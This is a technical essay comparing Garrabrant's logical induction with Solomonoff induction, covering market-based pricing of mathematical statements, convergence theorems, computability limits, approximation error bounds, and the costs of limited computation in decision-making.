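On any given day the prices may look quite unlike probabilities. The algorithm gives a price of zero to every statement that the combined trader does not trade that day, so a statement and its negation may both have a price of zero. It is also hard to see how a particular price came about. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the framework, that the updating mechanism "is not very transparent", and they hope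 for a more principled understanding of it. Their proof that no trader can exploit the market does not identify which traders profit or how the successful ones depend on each other. Anyone using the market to explain how the parts of a mind organise themselves would need to know both.

### What the criterion guarantees

"Logical Induction" (2016) lists seventeen properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Its method is designed to have two of them: a program can carry it out, and no efficient trader can exploit it. The paper then proves ten more from the second property, which it calls the logical induction criterion. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something about sound reasoning, although, as the paper acknowledges, several of the properties hold only in the limit. The basic method of proof is to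 suppose that the prices lack a property and describe a trader that would then make unlimited gains, though some of the properties follow directly from others.

The price of every statement converges to a limit. If a price instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents on every swing by buying one share at 40 cents or less and selling it at 60 or more. The trader would not have to predict when the price will turn, because the figures 40 and 60 are part of its program. The list contains every efficient trader, so it includes one with the right figures.

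This trader needs two adjustments. To avoid jumps, it starts buying at 45 cents and gradually increases its purchases to a full share at 40, and it sells gradually between 55 and 60. It also never holds more than one share. If it bought 10 shares on one swing, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the one after, it might profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

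The limiting prices obey the rules of probability because similar traders could exploit any violation. If the axioms prove a statement, its price tends to $1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying shares below their value after the proof appeared. A perfect Bayesian must be certain of every theorem from the start, while a logical inductor only becomes certain in the limit.

*Provability induction.* A crude program can also reach the right limit for theorems, by pricing every statement at $0 and raising the price to $1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors can learn to price theorems near $1 before their proofs appear. Suppose a fast program can write out a sequence of statements that are all theorems, but the first takes one day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100 and so on. Provability induction guarantees that the price of the nth statement on day n tends to $1 as n grows,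 even though the wait between day n and the proof keeps getting longer.

Suppose this failed, and the price of the day's statement was below 95 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 5 cents, and repeat this forever. The wait for each proof might be enormous, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline and the market charges no interest. The trader could therefore make unlimited gains while never risking more than $1.

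For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. They can prove it for any particular input, since running the program on that input gives a proof. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, so its price on day n tends to $1 as n grows, long before anyone could finish running the program on input n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After enough of them turn out to be true, Hardy starts to believe new ones before he has proofs.

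The three statements that the output is 0, that it is 1 and that it is 2 may each remain uncertain, but the sum of their prices also tends to $1. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each and waiting for the outcome, as it could with the statement at 30 cents and its negation at 50.

Provability induction also gives useful predictions about whether programs stop, which no program can decide in general. If a fast program lists programs that all stop, the probability assigned on day n to "program n stops" tends to one. If none of the listed programs ever stops, the axioms may not be able to prove this. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, they can refute "program n stops within f(n) steps", because a proof can trace the program for that many steps. The probability assigned to that statement on day n therefore tends to zero.

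*Learning pseudorandom frequencies.* Many statements have a definite answer that no fast program can predict. Examples include statements about the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function. This function grows so quickly that nobody could compute the digits as fast as they can write down statements about them. Suppose also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset of these positions where 7s appear more or less often than one time in ten. Then the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" on day n must tend to 10 cents.

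If the price were 8 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying on those days, and every hundred shares would cost $8 and return about $10. If it were 12 cents, the trader could sell a hundred shares for $12 and pay out about $10. In the proof, the trader never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, which limits its losses. The price of each statement will eventually go to zero or $1, once the deductive process reaches the digit. The 10% figure assumes that these digits of pi are hard to predict, which the result does not prove.

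Provability induction is a special case of this result, in which the frequency is 100%.

The paper also deals with blocks of statements that are all true or all false together. Suppose the first block contains one statement, the next ten, the next a hundred and so on, and the statements in a block are true if a certain hard digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digit should give each statement a probability of 50%. When a block of a billion statements turns out true, nearly all the statements the reasoner called 50% likely will have been true. Someone judging it only by that record could conclude that it was badly wrong when it was doing as well as it could. A stronger theorem shows that the market still learns to price such statements at 50 cents if no efficient method can predict the digits. The theorem covers only tests of the prices that put limited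 weight on new statements while earlier answers are still outstanding.

### Statements about the market's own prices

The market can also price statements about itself, and for some of them no price seems right. Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, lets us write a statement that amounts to "the price of this statement today is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, the statement is true, and anyone who bought a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, it is false, and anyone who sold a share keeps the 90 cents.

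*Paradox resistance* is the theorem that if there is one such statement for each day, its price on that day tends to 80 cents. If the price were 79 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and gain at least 21 cents a share. If it were 81 cents or more on infinitely many days, another trader could sell on those days and keep the whole price. Neither can happen in a logical inductor, and the same argument works for any distance from 80 cents.

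Without continuity, a trader could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell whenever it was 80 or more, and no price would balance its demand. With continuity, a trader might buy one share at 79 cents, sell one at 81 and change gradually in between, so at some price it does neither. Garrabrant and his co-authors interpret continuity as a limit on precision, since a trader can see the price but barely changes its trades when the price changes by a small enough amount. They argue that a market needs something like this limit to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own prices. They credit the limit with protecting logical inductors from paradoxes of self-reference, including when the statements are about later prices, where a form of self-trust holds.

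On any particular day the statement is still true or false, because the price is either below 80 cents or not. But over time the price gets so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't predict which side it will be on. If the price were always slightly below 80 cents, every share would be worth $1 and a trader could get rich by buying them. The proportion of true statements in the sequence therefore has to keep returning to values close to 80%.

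The paper illustrates this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks what probability you assign to this claim: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80%, which makes the claim look false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability falls below 80%, which makes it look true. You end up so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show a probability below it.

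### Statements about all numbers

Logical inductors learn less about claims that cover infinitely many cases. For example, if the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, a logical inductor learns to expect that a program searching for a contradiction in them will not find one in a search of a given length. But the axioms can neither prove nor refute the general claim that no search of any length will find one, so the limiting price of that claim stays strictly between $0 and $1.

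Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh criticise the framework for ignoring the structure of such claims, saying that it gives no information about how "x has this property", for a particular x, relates to "some x has this property". This is slightly overstated, because each particular case implies the existence claim, so in the limit the price of the existence claim is at least as high as that of any particular case. But the price of "every x has this property" need not approach $1 as the deductive process confirms one case after another. The logician Haim Gaifman had proposed that good reasoning should meet this requirement, and it is one of the seventeen properties in the 2016 paper. No computable method can meet it and also have fully consistent beliefs in the limit, so even a better-designed market would have to give up one of the two.

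They also object that the framework depends on a formal theory without giving a reason to believe it. They suggest that, ideally, we would trust formal theories because those theories make a lot of money on the market. In Garrabrant induction, the deductive process determines which statements are certain before any trading begins, and no trader can profit by betting against those statements.

A partial reply is that a market can start from bare logic, with no mathematical axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market would give positive probability to all the standard axioms of set theory being true together, provided they are consistent. This leaves the axioms open to doubt, but it does not show why belief in them should grow. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different market, where the owner of a share in "some x has this property" can exchange it for a share in the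 claim that at least one member of a finite list has the property. The owner chooses the list, so the share is valuable to someone who can find an example.

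## What the two frameworks share and where they differ

Garrabrant induction takes its basic plan from Solomonoff induction. Both combine the outputs of an enormous class of programs, often called experts, and determine each expert's influence by its record. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. The deductive process gives it only a series of verdicts on numbered statements, such as "#8517 is false", much as Solomonoff's predictor receives only 0s and 1s.

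| | Solomonoff induction | Garrabrant induction |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The next bit of a data stream | The truth of every statement in a formal language |
| Experts | Programs that predict the whole stream | Traders that bet on whichever statements they choose |
| Starting influence | 2^(−length of program) | Depends on a trader's place in an arbitrary list |
| Correction | Bayesian updating after each bit | Trades move prices, and profits or losses change how much a trader can bet |
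| What a program can compute | Estimates that rise towards M | Each day's prices, but not their limits |
| Guarantee | Total log loss at most a constant above that of any computable predictor | No efficient trader makes unlimited gains at limited risk |
| Beliefs about itself | The error bound excludes streams that react to M's forecasts | Prices of statements about the prices become accurate over time |

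In the LessWrong discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a critic objects to the arbitrary list of traders because good results in practice would depend on a good order, which the theory does not supply. A defender replies that one could weight traders by program length, as Solomonoff did, because simple patterns are likely to matter more, but does not know whether two different reference machines would produce similar markets. Even without this weighting, a preference for simplicity appears in the limit. If the axioms do not refute a statement and the shortest program that prints it is κ bits long, the statement's limiting price is at least a fixed constant times 2^(−κ).

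Both guarantees limit how much a bettor can win. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each bit at M's odds, dividing her money according to a 21-bit hypothesis. By dominance, she can never have more than 2^21 dollars, or about $2.1 million. In Garrabrant's algorithm, the copy of the 20th trader with a loss cap of $1 has a weight of 2^(−21). The combined trader gains at most $1 and its other members lose at most $2 in total, so this copy can win at most 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million.

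Solomonoff's gambler learns the result of each bet at once and can stake her winnings on the next bit. If she doubles her money every time, she reaches the ceiling on her winnings after 21 bets, which is why M makes so few mistakes on a simple stream. A trader in Garrabrant induction may have to wait years for a proof before it can bet the same money again, so we can't infer much from the ceiling on its winnings about how long the prices will stay wrong.

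### Whole streams and single corrections

The largest structural difference is in how much an expert has to predict. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses gives a probability for every bit, and its weight depends on all of those probabilities. A trader in Garrabrant induction can bet on one regularity and ignore everything else. For example, if a statement and its negation together cost less than $1, the trader can buy both without modeling what the statement means.

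Suppose Ruth records two bits for each delivery, one for whether it was late and one for whether the invoice was wrong. No program could find a pattern in the lateness, but the invoice is always wrong. Hypothesis A gives each delivery a 50% probability of being late and each invoice a 100% probability of being wrong. Hypothesis B correctly predicts, with certainty, which deliveries will be late. It also predicts wrong invoices, except at every fourth delivery, where it gives a 90% probability to a correct one.

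Over four deliveries, B's knowledge of lateness multiplies its weight by 16 relative to A's. Its bad forecast about the fourth invoice then divides its weight by 10, leaving a net gain of 1.6 times relative to A. If A and B start with equal weights, the mixture gives a probability of about 85% to the fourth invoice being correct. At later fourth deliveries this rises to nearly 90% and stays there forever. A never makes a mistake about invoices, but B's success with lateness outweighs this. In a market, a trader could buy "this invoice is wrong" whenever the price was low. It would profit every time, however much other traders knew about lateness, so the price could not keep falling.

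No program can compute the lateness in advance, so B is not among M's hypotheses and M avoids this particular trap. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that M can detect any computable pattern in part of a stream, even if the rest has no structure. The result requires rescaling M's forecasts, because without it M can fail to predict very simple patterns.

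It may learn such patterns slowly. If a k-bit program generates the whole stream, M's errors add up to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) proved in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that when only some of the bits follow a pattern, the total error on those bits can exceed any fixed limit, though it grows no faster than roughly the square of the logarithm of the stream's length. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the bound on it roughly quadruples with each extra bit in the pattern's description, and nobody knows whether a much smaller bound holds.

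Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtained a far better bound for classification, where the predictor labels items one after another. One example is telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, although a program that predicted the films themselves would be very complex. For rules that run within a fixed time limit, the bound on the squared errors grows only polynomially with the rule's length.

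M can therefore learn part of a stream, but this depends on which hypotheses the mixture contains, and adding B would prevent this. A market can learn the pattern in the invoices even if someone adds traders with uncomputable knowledge of lateness, because the invoice trader can profit from that pattern alone.

### The dispute over computability

Informal accounts often present Solomonoff induction as the uncomputable ideal and Garrabrant induction as the computable one. Some readers object that this difference depends only on which version of each method people usually describe. Putting a time limit on Solomonoff's programs makes the mixture computable, and every computable market can be exploited by some trader if the traders have no time limit.

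An argument like Putnam's shows why. Take any computable market and, for each day, the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". A trader with unlimited time can run the market's program to find the price, and so whether the statement is true. It then buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents either way. The trader fixes its order in advance, so the order does not jump as the price changes. By waiting for each bet to settle before making another, the trader gains without limit and never risks more than $1.

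The same argument shows that no program can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time, since an efficient trader could then run that program too. In both frameworks, the predictor needs more computing power than its experts.

The theory is not trivial even with unlimited traders. One of them could search for a proof of each statement and bet on the result, but the criterion allows every trader a finite profit, so prices can take time to reach their limits, however much the traders know.

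The usual contrast also compares the daily output of Garrabrant induction with the limit of Solomonoff induction. A program can compute each day's prices, but it can also compute each stage of the approximation to M. It can approach both the limiting prices and M's forecasts, but it can't tell how close it is to either. A participant in the LessWrong discussion explains why this is true of the prices. If a program could find every limiting price to within 25 cents, we could use it to collect all the statements with estimates above 50 cents. The collection would include every provable statement and no refutable one, and logicians have proved that no program can sort statements in this way.

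Garrabrant induction's advantage at finite times comes from theorems, such as provability induction, about its prices before they converge. The simple method of approximating M has no comparable guarantee about its intermediate stages.

### What the limiting beliefs cover

To compare the methods as predictors of data, Garrabrant and colleagues add a symbol to the language for each bit of a stream. The axioms say nothing about these symbols. Let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the statement that the stream begins with x. The first of two theorems says that there is a constant C, greater than zero, such that for every string x,

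P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x)

The limiting prices therefore dominate M, and their total log loss exceeds M's by at most a constant.

Suppose this were false. Then for any factor, such as 100, some string would have a limiting price below a hundredth of M's probability for it. A trader can use estimates that rise towards M, and spend $1 on shares in strings that cost less than a hundredth of the current estimate. If the stream came from M, the shares would be worth at least $100 on average, so they are worth at least that much for some possible stream. That stream always remains plausible, because the axioms don't constrain the bits.

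A single trader can combine many such bets. It risks 50 cents on strings that are underpriced by a factor of 4, 25 cents on strings underpriced by a factor of 16, 12.5 cents at a factor of 64, and so on. It risks $1 in total, but the possible payouts are $2, $4, $8 and so on without limit. No trader can exploit a logical inductor in this way, so the theorem must be true.

The second theorem is that M does not dominate the limiting prices. For every positive fraction, however small, M assigns some string a probability less than that fraction of the string's limiting price.

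The proof numbers all programs and uses infinite strings of bits that work like answer keys. If program n stops and prints 0 or 1, the nth bit of a key must match what it printed. Otherwise the bit can be either, so there are many keys. No program can produce a key, because we could then write another program that looked up its own entry and printed the opposite.

The limiting prices nevertheless give positive probability to the set of keys. A program can list the requirements for a key one at a time, as it computes what other programs print. These requirements are consistent with one another and with the axioms. So, as with the axioms of set theory, the limiting prices give positive probability to all of them being true together.

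M gives the keys a probability of zero. Suppose it gave them 10% in total. We could then find a finite set of opening strings that includes the opening of every key and has a probability of at most 12%. To find the nth bit of a key, we would run the approximation to M until it had assigned 8% to longer strings with these openings, and choose the value of the nth bit that had more of that probability. If this value were wrong, at least 4% would belong to strings that are not openings of keys. That would leave at most 8% for the keys, which contradicts the 10%. The procedure would produce a key, which no program can do.

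This argument works for M because the estimates of M never fall, so any weight the program finds is permanent. A price can rise to 8% and fall again, so the argument does not work for the limiting prices.

Completions of arithmetic, which settle every statement the axioms leave open without creating a contradiction, behave like the keys. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the limiting prices give positive probability to completions of Peano arithmetic, while M gives them none. It is therefore unsafe to reason about arithmetic by numbering its statements and updating M on more axioms each day. M's probability for the growing list of axioms tends to zero, and the updated probabilities may behave badly because they are ratios of numbers that tend to zero.

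The two theorems are evidence against calling Garrabrant induction "narrower" in what it covers. Its limiting beliefs give positive probability to every possibility that M does, and to some that M gives zero probability. The word better describes its internal structure, since the algorithm specifies traders, budgets and a way of setting prices.

A market that dominates M in the limit may not predict Ruth's next delivery better than M would. The theorems concern prices in the limit of unlimited computation, and on any given day the price of every statement about the stream could be zero. But a single market can cover both observations and mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reserving some symbols for the pixels of a webcam and others for mathematics, though they leave the details to later work.

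### Global and local consistency

Solomonoff induction combines its hypotheses in one weighted mixture, and each new bit updates all their weights at once. This leaves nothing to work out later, so contradictions cannot build up.

A logical inductor has a single coherent distribution only in the limit. On day 17, for example, "A and B" might cost 12 cents while B costs 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 1,200% if B is true. Garrabrant and colleagues cap these conditional prices at 100% and prove that they still form a logical inductor when B is added to the axioms.

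Prices become consistent in some respects before the limit. Suppose a fast program writes out groups of seven statements, and exactly three in each group are true, but it is hard to tell which three. For large enough n, the prices of the nth group on day n add up to about $3, even while each statement remains uncertain. One trader can enforce this by buying or selling all seven shares together, while another enforces a connection between one of the seven and some other statement. The same result holds for any linear relation between statements that a fast program can write down, although there is no guarantee of how soon the prices will reflect it.

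The algorithm's search for a fixed point sets all the day's prices together, but it only balances the traders' demands, so a contradiction can remain if no active trader bets against it. This makes Garrabrant induction attractive to people who think real minds keep related beliefs consistent without ever making the whole set consistent. Probabilistic dependency graphs, another way of representing beliefs that may conflict, appeal to them for the same reason.

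### Room for almost any organisation

A typical proof about logical inductors relies on only one trader in the class, the one that would exploit any market lacking the property being proved. The theorem therefore holds whether the other traders specialise, copy one another or work alone, and it gives no reason to expect one of these arrangements over another. The proof of M's dominance similarly relies on only one program, the one that imitates the true source.

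Both classes contain very different experts. One efficient trader might model two others and bet on what they will do next, while another only checks that each statement has the same price as its double negation. Some of Solomonoff's programs simulate Ruth's whole refit, including every conversation between her and the joiner, while others copy out a stored record of deliveries. Two programs with the same length and output contribute equally to M.

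The logical induction criterion allows even more than the algorithm, because it applies only to the prices, which need not come from a market of traders. Young notes that Solomonoff induction is similar, since some predictors have the same optimality properties as M without being Solomonoff mixtures.

The criterion also allows any finite history of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days, for instance by setting every price to zero on day 23. Someone who observed an agent's beliefs for its whole finite life would therefore never see anything that the criterion rules out, whether or not the agent's parts had learned to divide up their work.

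Garrabrant and colleagues present this generality as a feature. One could still build a market from the traders' bets after setting a stricter time limit, or after hiding the prices and letting traders see only random samples based on them. A theory of why some traders come to rely on others would have to add something that this method leaves open, such as a narrower class of traders or rules for how they deal with one another.

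## Limited computing time and the choice of what to think about

No program can compute M, so nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction. A program can carry out Garrabrant induction, but nobody could run it long enough to get useful prices. The objection that computing time is limited therefore needs a separate answer for each theory.

### Two defences that conflict

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its forecasts depend on the choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that the differences disappear as data accumulate. The versions of M for any two machines dominate each other, so by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem, each version assigns probability 1 to the two versions' forecasts converging.

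Critics also complain that M is uncomputable, and defenders reply that programs can approximate it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the defenders' argument.

Sterkenburg asks how someone would use an approximation. To make a forecast tonight, Ruth has to stop the program at some point and use its current figure. If a computable rule tells her when to stop, the program and the rule together form a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. If no computable rule tells her when to stop, she can't use the approximation.

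Two computable approximations can fail on different sequences, and then more data may never make their predictions agree. Ruth's mixture of three hypotheses could not learn the record in which the first delivery is late and all the others are on time. Suppose the joiner uses the same mixture but adds this pattern, with a starting weight of 1/8. After one late delivery and ten punctual ones, he gives the next delivery a 99.95% chance of being on time, while Ruth still gives it 50%. As the punctual deliveries continue, he becomes almost certain that the supplier will never be late again, but Ruth, who has seen the same deliveries, gives that a probability of zero.

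Larger mixtures have the same problem. A mixture of all the programs that meet some time limit can't learn a sequence designed to defeat it, but a mixture with a longer limit can. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one predictor assigns positive probability to something to which another assigns probability zero, the first must also assign positive probability to the two approaching total disagreement as they receive the same data.

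Defenders therefore face a dilemma. The versions of M that converge with one another are uncomputable, so nobody can use them to make a forecast. If people use computable approximations instead, the choice of machine and of how to approximate may affect the forecasts forever.

Ruth's forecasts come from a physical process that a program could presumably imitate, so a computable prior would describe them at least as well as M would. It is therefore hard to see what would make M her real prior, even if one replies that she only uses the approximation to calculate, as an engineer uses 3.14 for pi.

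Defenders could instead accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. This would restore convergence, but everyone would then rule out some computable sequences before seeing any data, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such assumptions. Solomonoff himself welcomed the choice of machine as a way to put in prior knowledge. Someone who shares that view would expect lasting disagreement, and for them the dilemma counts only against the claim that the method is universal.

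The most practical reply is to give up universality and keep a weaker guarantee. Sterkenburg shows that the log-loss bound holds for a mixture of any countable pool of predictors, on every sequence. If the pool contains only programs with a suitable time limit, a computer can run the mixture. Ruth's small mixture also has this guarantee. It gives the fair coin an initial weight of 1/4, so its total loss never exceeds the coin's by more than 2 bits. On the record the joiner learned, she loses one bit on every delivery, as does the best hypothesis in her pool.

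### What an approximation can lose

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measured how much worse forecasts become when a predictor approximates a Bayesian mixture. Let η be the extra log loss, in bits, that the approximation would have on average if the mixture generated the data. Averaged over the mixture's sources according to their weights, the total squared error rises by at most about 0.69η, but for a single source with weight w, it can rise by roughly η/w.

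Suppose the mixture gives one record of deliveries a probability of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. An approximation matches the mixture everywhere else, but after that record it gives 50% for each of the next 10,000 deliveries. The extra loss is at most 10,000 bits and arises only after that record, so η is less than 0.01. If Ruth's supplier produces that record and then follows a simple pattern, she gets 10,000 worthless forecasts.

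With Solomonoff's weights, the worst-case penalty is about η × 2^K(μ), so it doubles with each extra bit in the source's description. Li and Teng proved that a penalty of this size can occur for infinitely many computable sources. They suggest this helps explain why learned predictors, such as language models, can do very well on average and badly in rare situations. Changing the universal machine can also raise the bound on the average penalty. If description lengths on the two machines differ by up to 20 bits, the bound can grow by a factor of 4^20, or about a trillion.

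Putnam's argument still applies to these results. If η were finite over an endless stream, the approximation would eventually learn every computable sequence, which no program can do. But a program can keep η small for a stream of fixed length, such as the next 1,000 deliveries, and the bounds still hold there.

Li and Teng also describe a remedy: training the predictor more on important families of sources, though someone still has to decide which families are important. If such a family supplies a tenth of the training data, its average penalty depends on about 10η, however rare the family was originally.

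Finding a good approximation is a separate problem. Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, imagines a supercomputer searching for programs that reproduce fifty years of stock prices, with a time limit on each program. The computer runs out of time before it finds anything useful, because useful programs that match every price exactly are extremely rare. Human forecasters instead smooth the data, ignore what they can't explain and accept some errors.

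Solomonoff induction gives weight to imperfect models. Suppose a model gets 100 bits wrong out of 10,000. Adding a list of its mistakes turns it into an exact program, and the list takes about 800 bits. But a search that tried lists at random would have about 2^800 to try. Commenters on *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a forum post about the same problem, point out that a hypothesis can be a probability distribution instead of a program with one fixed output. "This model is right 99% of the time" is a short hypothesis of this kind, and it doesn't require a list of mistakes.

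Ruth would still have to choose between models. Manfred proposes weighing the expected benefit of a model's accuracy against the time and energy the model uses. A commenter adds that a system which tries to predict all its observations wastes computation on details that don't help with its task. For example, the supplier's invoice numbers may follow a pattern that Ruth would need weeks to discover and that would make no difference to the refit.

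### Limited traders in an unlimited market

*Math for AI safety* presents Garrabrant induction as a way for a "computationally bounded agent" to update its confidence while it waits for proofs. The traders have limited computing time, but the inductor has to run every trader that has joined so far and then find the day's prices. The criterion sets no limit on how long this takes.

The search for prices could be enormous. With 20 statements and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^40 (101^20) possible price lists, and the algorithm may have to check each one against up to a million combinations of true and false. It also needs finer fractions over time, because the gain it allows the combined trader halves each day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "underspecified", since it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

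A "day" is therefore a numbered round of calculation. If day n took 2^n seconds, day 40 would last about 35,000 years. By provability induction, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proof takes to find. But a simple proof search on the same computer might find the proof before the inductor had finished calculating that day's prices. The inductor saves time only when the search takes longer than its own calculation. This is true for some statements, but not for the finishing date of Ruth's forty tasks, which her spreadsheet can work out in less than a second.

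It would help to know how long to wait for a theorem's price to become high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate this for every statement. Suppose a program f took a statement and a margin, such as 5 cents, and returned a day after which the statement's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the statement was a theorem. We could then find out whether any statement was a theorem by running two searches side by side:

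1. Look for a proof of the statement.
2. For margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day later than the one f returned on which the price is at least that margin below $1.

If the statement is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds for some small enough margin. Running both searches would therefore always determine whether a statement is a theorem. But no program can do this for every statement in a theory that includes basic arithmetic, so f cannot exist.

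This limit also applies to methods that don't use markets, such as a program that prices every statement at zero until it finds a proof. A computable bound on that program's wait would again let us decide which statements are theorems. The limit doesn't rule out useful bounds for particular kinds of statement. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the tradeoff between a logical inductor's running time and how quickly its prices converge.

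The logical induction criterion doesn't require anything by a particular date. A logical inductor remains one however its prices are changed on finitely many days, a property called *closure under finite perturbations*. Suppose we set the price of "1 + 1 = 2" to one cent for the first million days. A trader that buys one share on each of those days makes $990,000, but this doesn't count as exploitation because the profit is finite.

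To see why the theorem holds, suppose some trader could exploit the altered market. We could then write a second trader for the original market that stores the million days of false prices in its program, uses them to compute the first trader's orders, and places the same ones. After the first million days both traders face the same prices and make the same gains, so their total profits differ by at most a fixed amount. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

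A market whose prices are absurd for its first million days can therefore still meet the criterion. The ceiling that Garrabrant's algorithm puts on each trader's winnings doesn't rule this out on its own. For the 20th trader, with a loss cap of $1, the ceiling is about $6.3 million, which would allow a 99-cent mistake on more than six million days. The prices may well improve much sooner, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

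### Thinking about a question that matters

Even a fast logical inductor would have no way to concentrate on Ruth's question. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked for a version of probability theory that took into account the time and effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a related requirement, *decision rationality*, under which a reasoner should be able to work on the claims that matter to a decision and use only as much computation as the decision needs. They acknowledge that their algorithm does not meet it. For example, there is no obvious way to make the algorithm spend more of its computation on Goldbach's conjecture when someone wants to know about it.

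"Logical Induction" suggests that a separate program could direct work on a conjecture, using a partly trained logical inductor to find out which facts are likely to be related to it. Sometimes the program might decide that training the inductor further was the best use of its time. This idea, which the paper describes as speculative, still leaves the choice of what to think about to the separate program.

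A small example shows what such a program would need to know. A second electrician gives Ruth 20 minutes to accept his offer. Hiring him costs $1,000 and ensures that the forty tasks will be finished on time. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they will overrun without him, which would cost her $3,000.

Ruth is away from her spreadsheet and has to calculate by hand. Each step takes a minute, which she values at $1. A rough estimate takes 10 steps and is right 90% of the time, both when the tasks will overrun and when they won't. A full calculation takes 100 steps and proves the answer, but she learns nothing from it until it is complete.

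If Ruth decides immediately, she should turn the electrician down, since the expected cost of an overrun is $900. Over 100 such occasions, the tasks would overrun on 30, and the estimate would predict 27 of these. It would also wrongly predict an overrun on 7 of the other 70. If she followed the estimate, she would hire the electrician 34 times, for $34,000, and suffer three overruns, for $9,000, an average of $430 per occasion.

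| Plan | Steps | Expected cost of decision | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 0 | $900 | $0 | $900 |
| Make the estimate | 10 | $430 | $10 | $440 |
| Start the proof and stop at the deadline | 20 | $900 | $20 | $920 |
| Finish the proof, if there were no deadline | 100 | $300 | $100 | $400 |

Ruth should do the full calculation unless she faces the deadline. In that case she should make the estimate, because starting the proof would be worse than not thinking at all.

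To fill in the table, she needed her options and their costs, the current probability of an overrun, the length and reliability of each calculation, the value of a minute and the deadline. A logical inductor could in principle supply some of these. It can assign probabilities to "the tasks overrun", "the estimate predicts an overrun" and their conjunction, as well as to "this program stops within 100 steps". But its definition includes neither the $3,000 nor a rule for choosing a row of the table, and the "cost of time" column doesn't include the time the inductor takes to compute its probabilities.

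Solomonoff induction can't represent even the benefit of the proof, because it leaves no calculation undone that could change its forecasts.

### Making the cost of thinking part of rationality

*Rational metareasoning* treats a computation as an action with costs and benefits. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the approach around 1990, building on earlier work by I. J. Good. They define the value of a computation roughly as follows:

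value of a computation = expected value of the best action after it − expected value of the best action now − cost of the computation

For Ruth's estimate, this is −430 − (−900) − 10, or $460. She should keep thinking as long as some available computation has a positive value, and act once none does.

Looking only one computation ahead can give the wrong answer. Suppose there is no deadline, and Ruth divides the proof into ten stages of 10 minutes each. The first stage alone can't change her decision, so its value is −$10 and she never starts, even though the whole proof is worth $500. She could avoid this mistake by comparing whole sequences of computations. In 2012, Nicholas Hay and colleagues analysed the choice of computations as a sequential decision problem. But working out the best sequence can also take a long time. Under her original deadline, if Ruth spent 15 minutes on her table,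 she would no longer have time for the estimate.

*Bounded optimality* avoids an endless series of decisions about how to decide. Russell and Devika Subramanian set out the theory in the 1990s. Given a particular machine, a class of environments and a measure of success, a program is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on that machine would do better on average in those environments. The program does not have to calculate the value of its computations, and any time it spends doing so counts against it.

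On Ruth's problem, a program that always makes the estimate has an expected cost of $440. One that first spends five minutes deciding whether to make it costs $445, so those five minutes are wasted. But suppose half of her problems are of another kind, where deciding at once costs $900 and the estimate is useless. Always making the estimate now costs an average of $675. If two minutes of thought reliably tell her which kind of problem she has, the average falls to $672. Under the theory, thinking about what to think about is therefore worthwhile in this example if sorting the problems takes less than five minutes.

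This precision makes the answer less general, because the best program may change with the deadline, the machine's speed or the mix of problems, and the theory gives no general method of finding it. Russell and Subramanian therefore also proposed a weaker standard, under which a program run on a machine faster by some constant factor must match the best program only on sufficiently hard problems.

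A program can sometimes meet a standard like this without knowing its deadline. It runs a 1-step version of its calculation, then a 2-step version, then a 4-step version and so on. Whenever someone interrupts it, the last version it finished used at least about a quarter of the total time. If longer versions never give worse answers, running the program on a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

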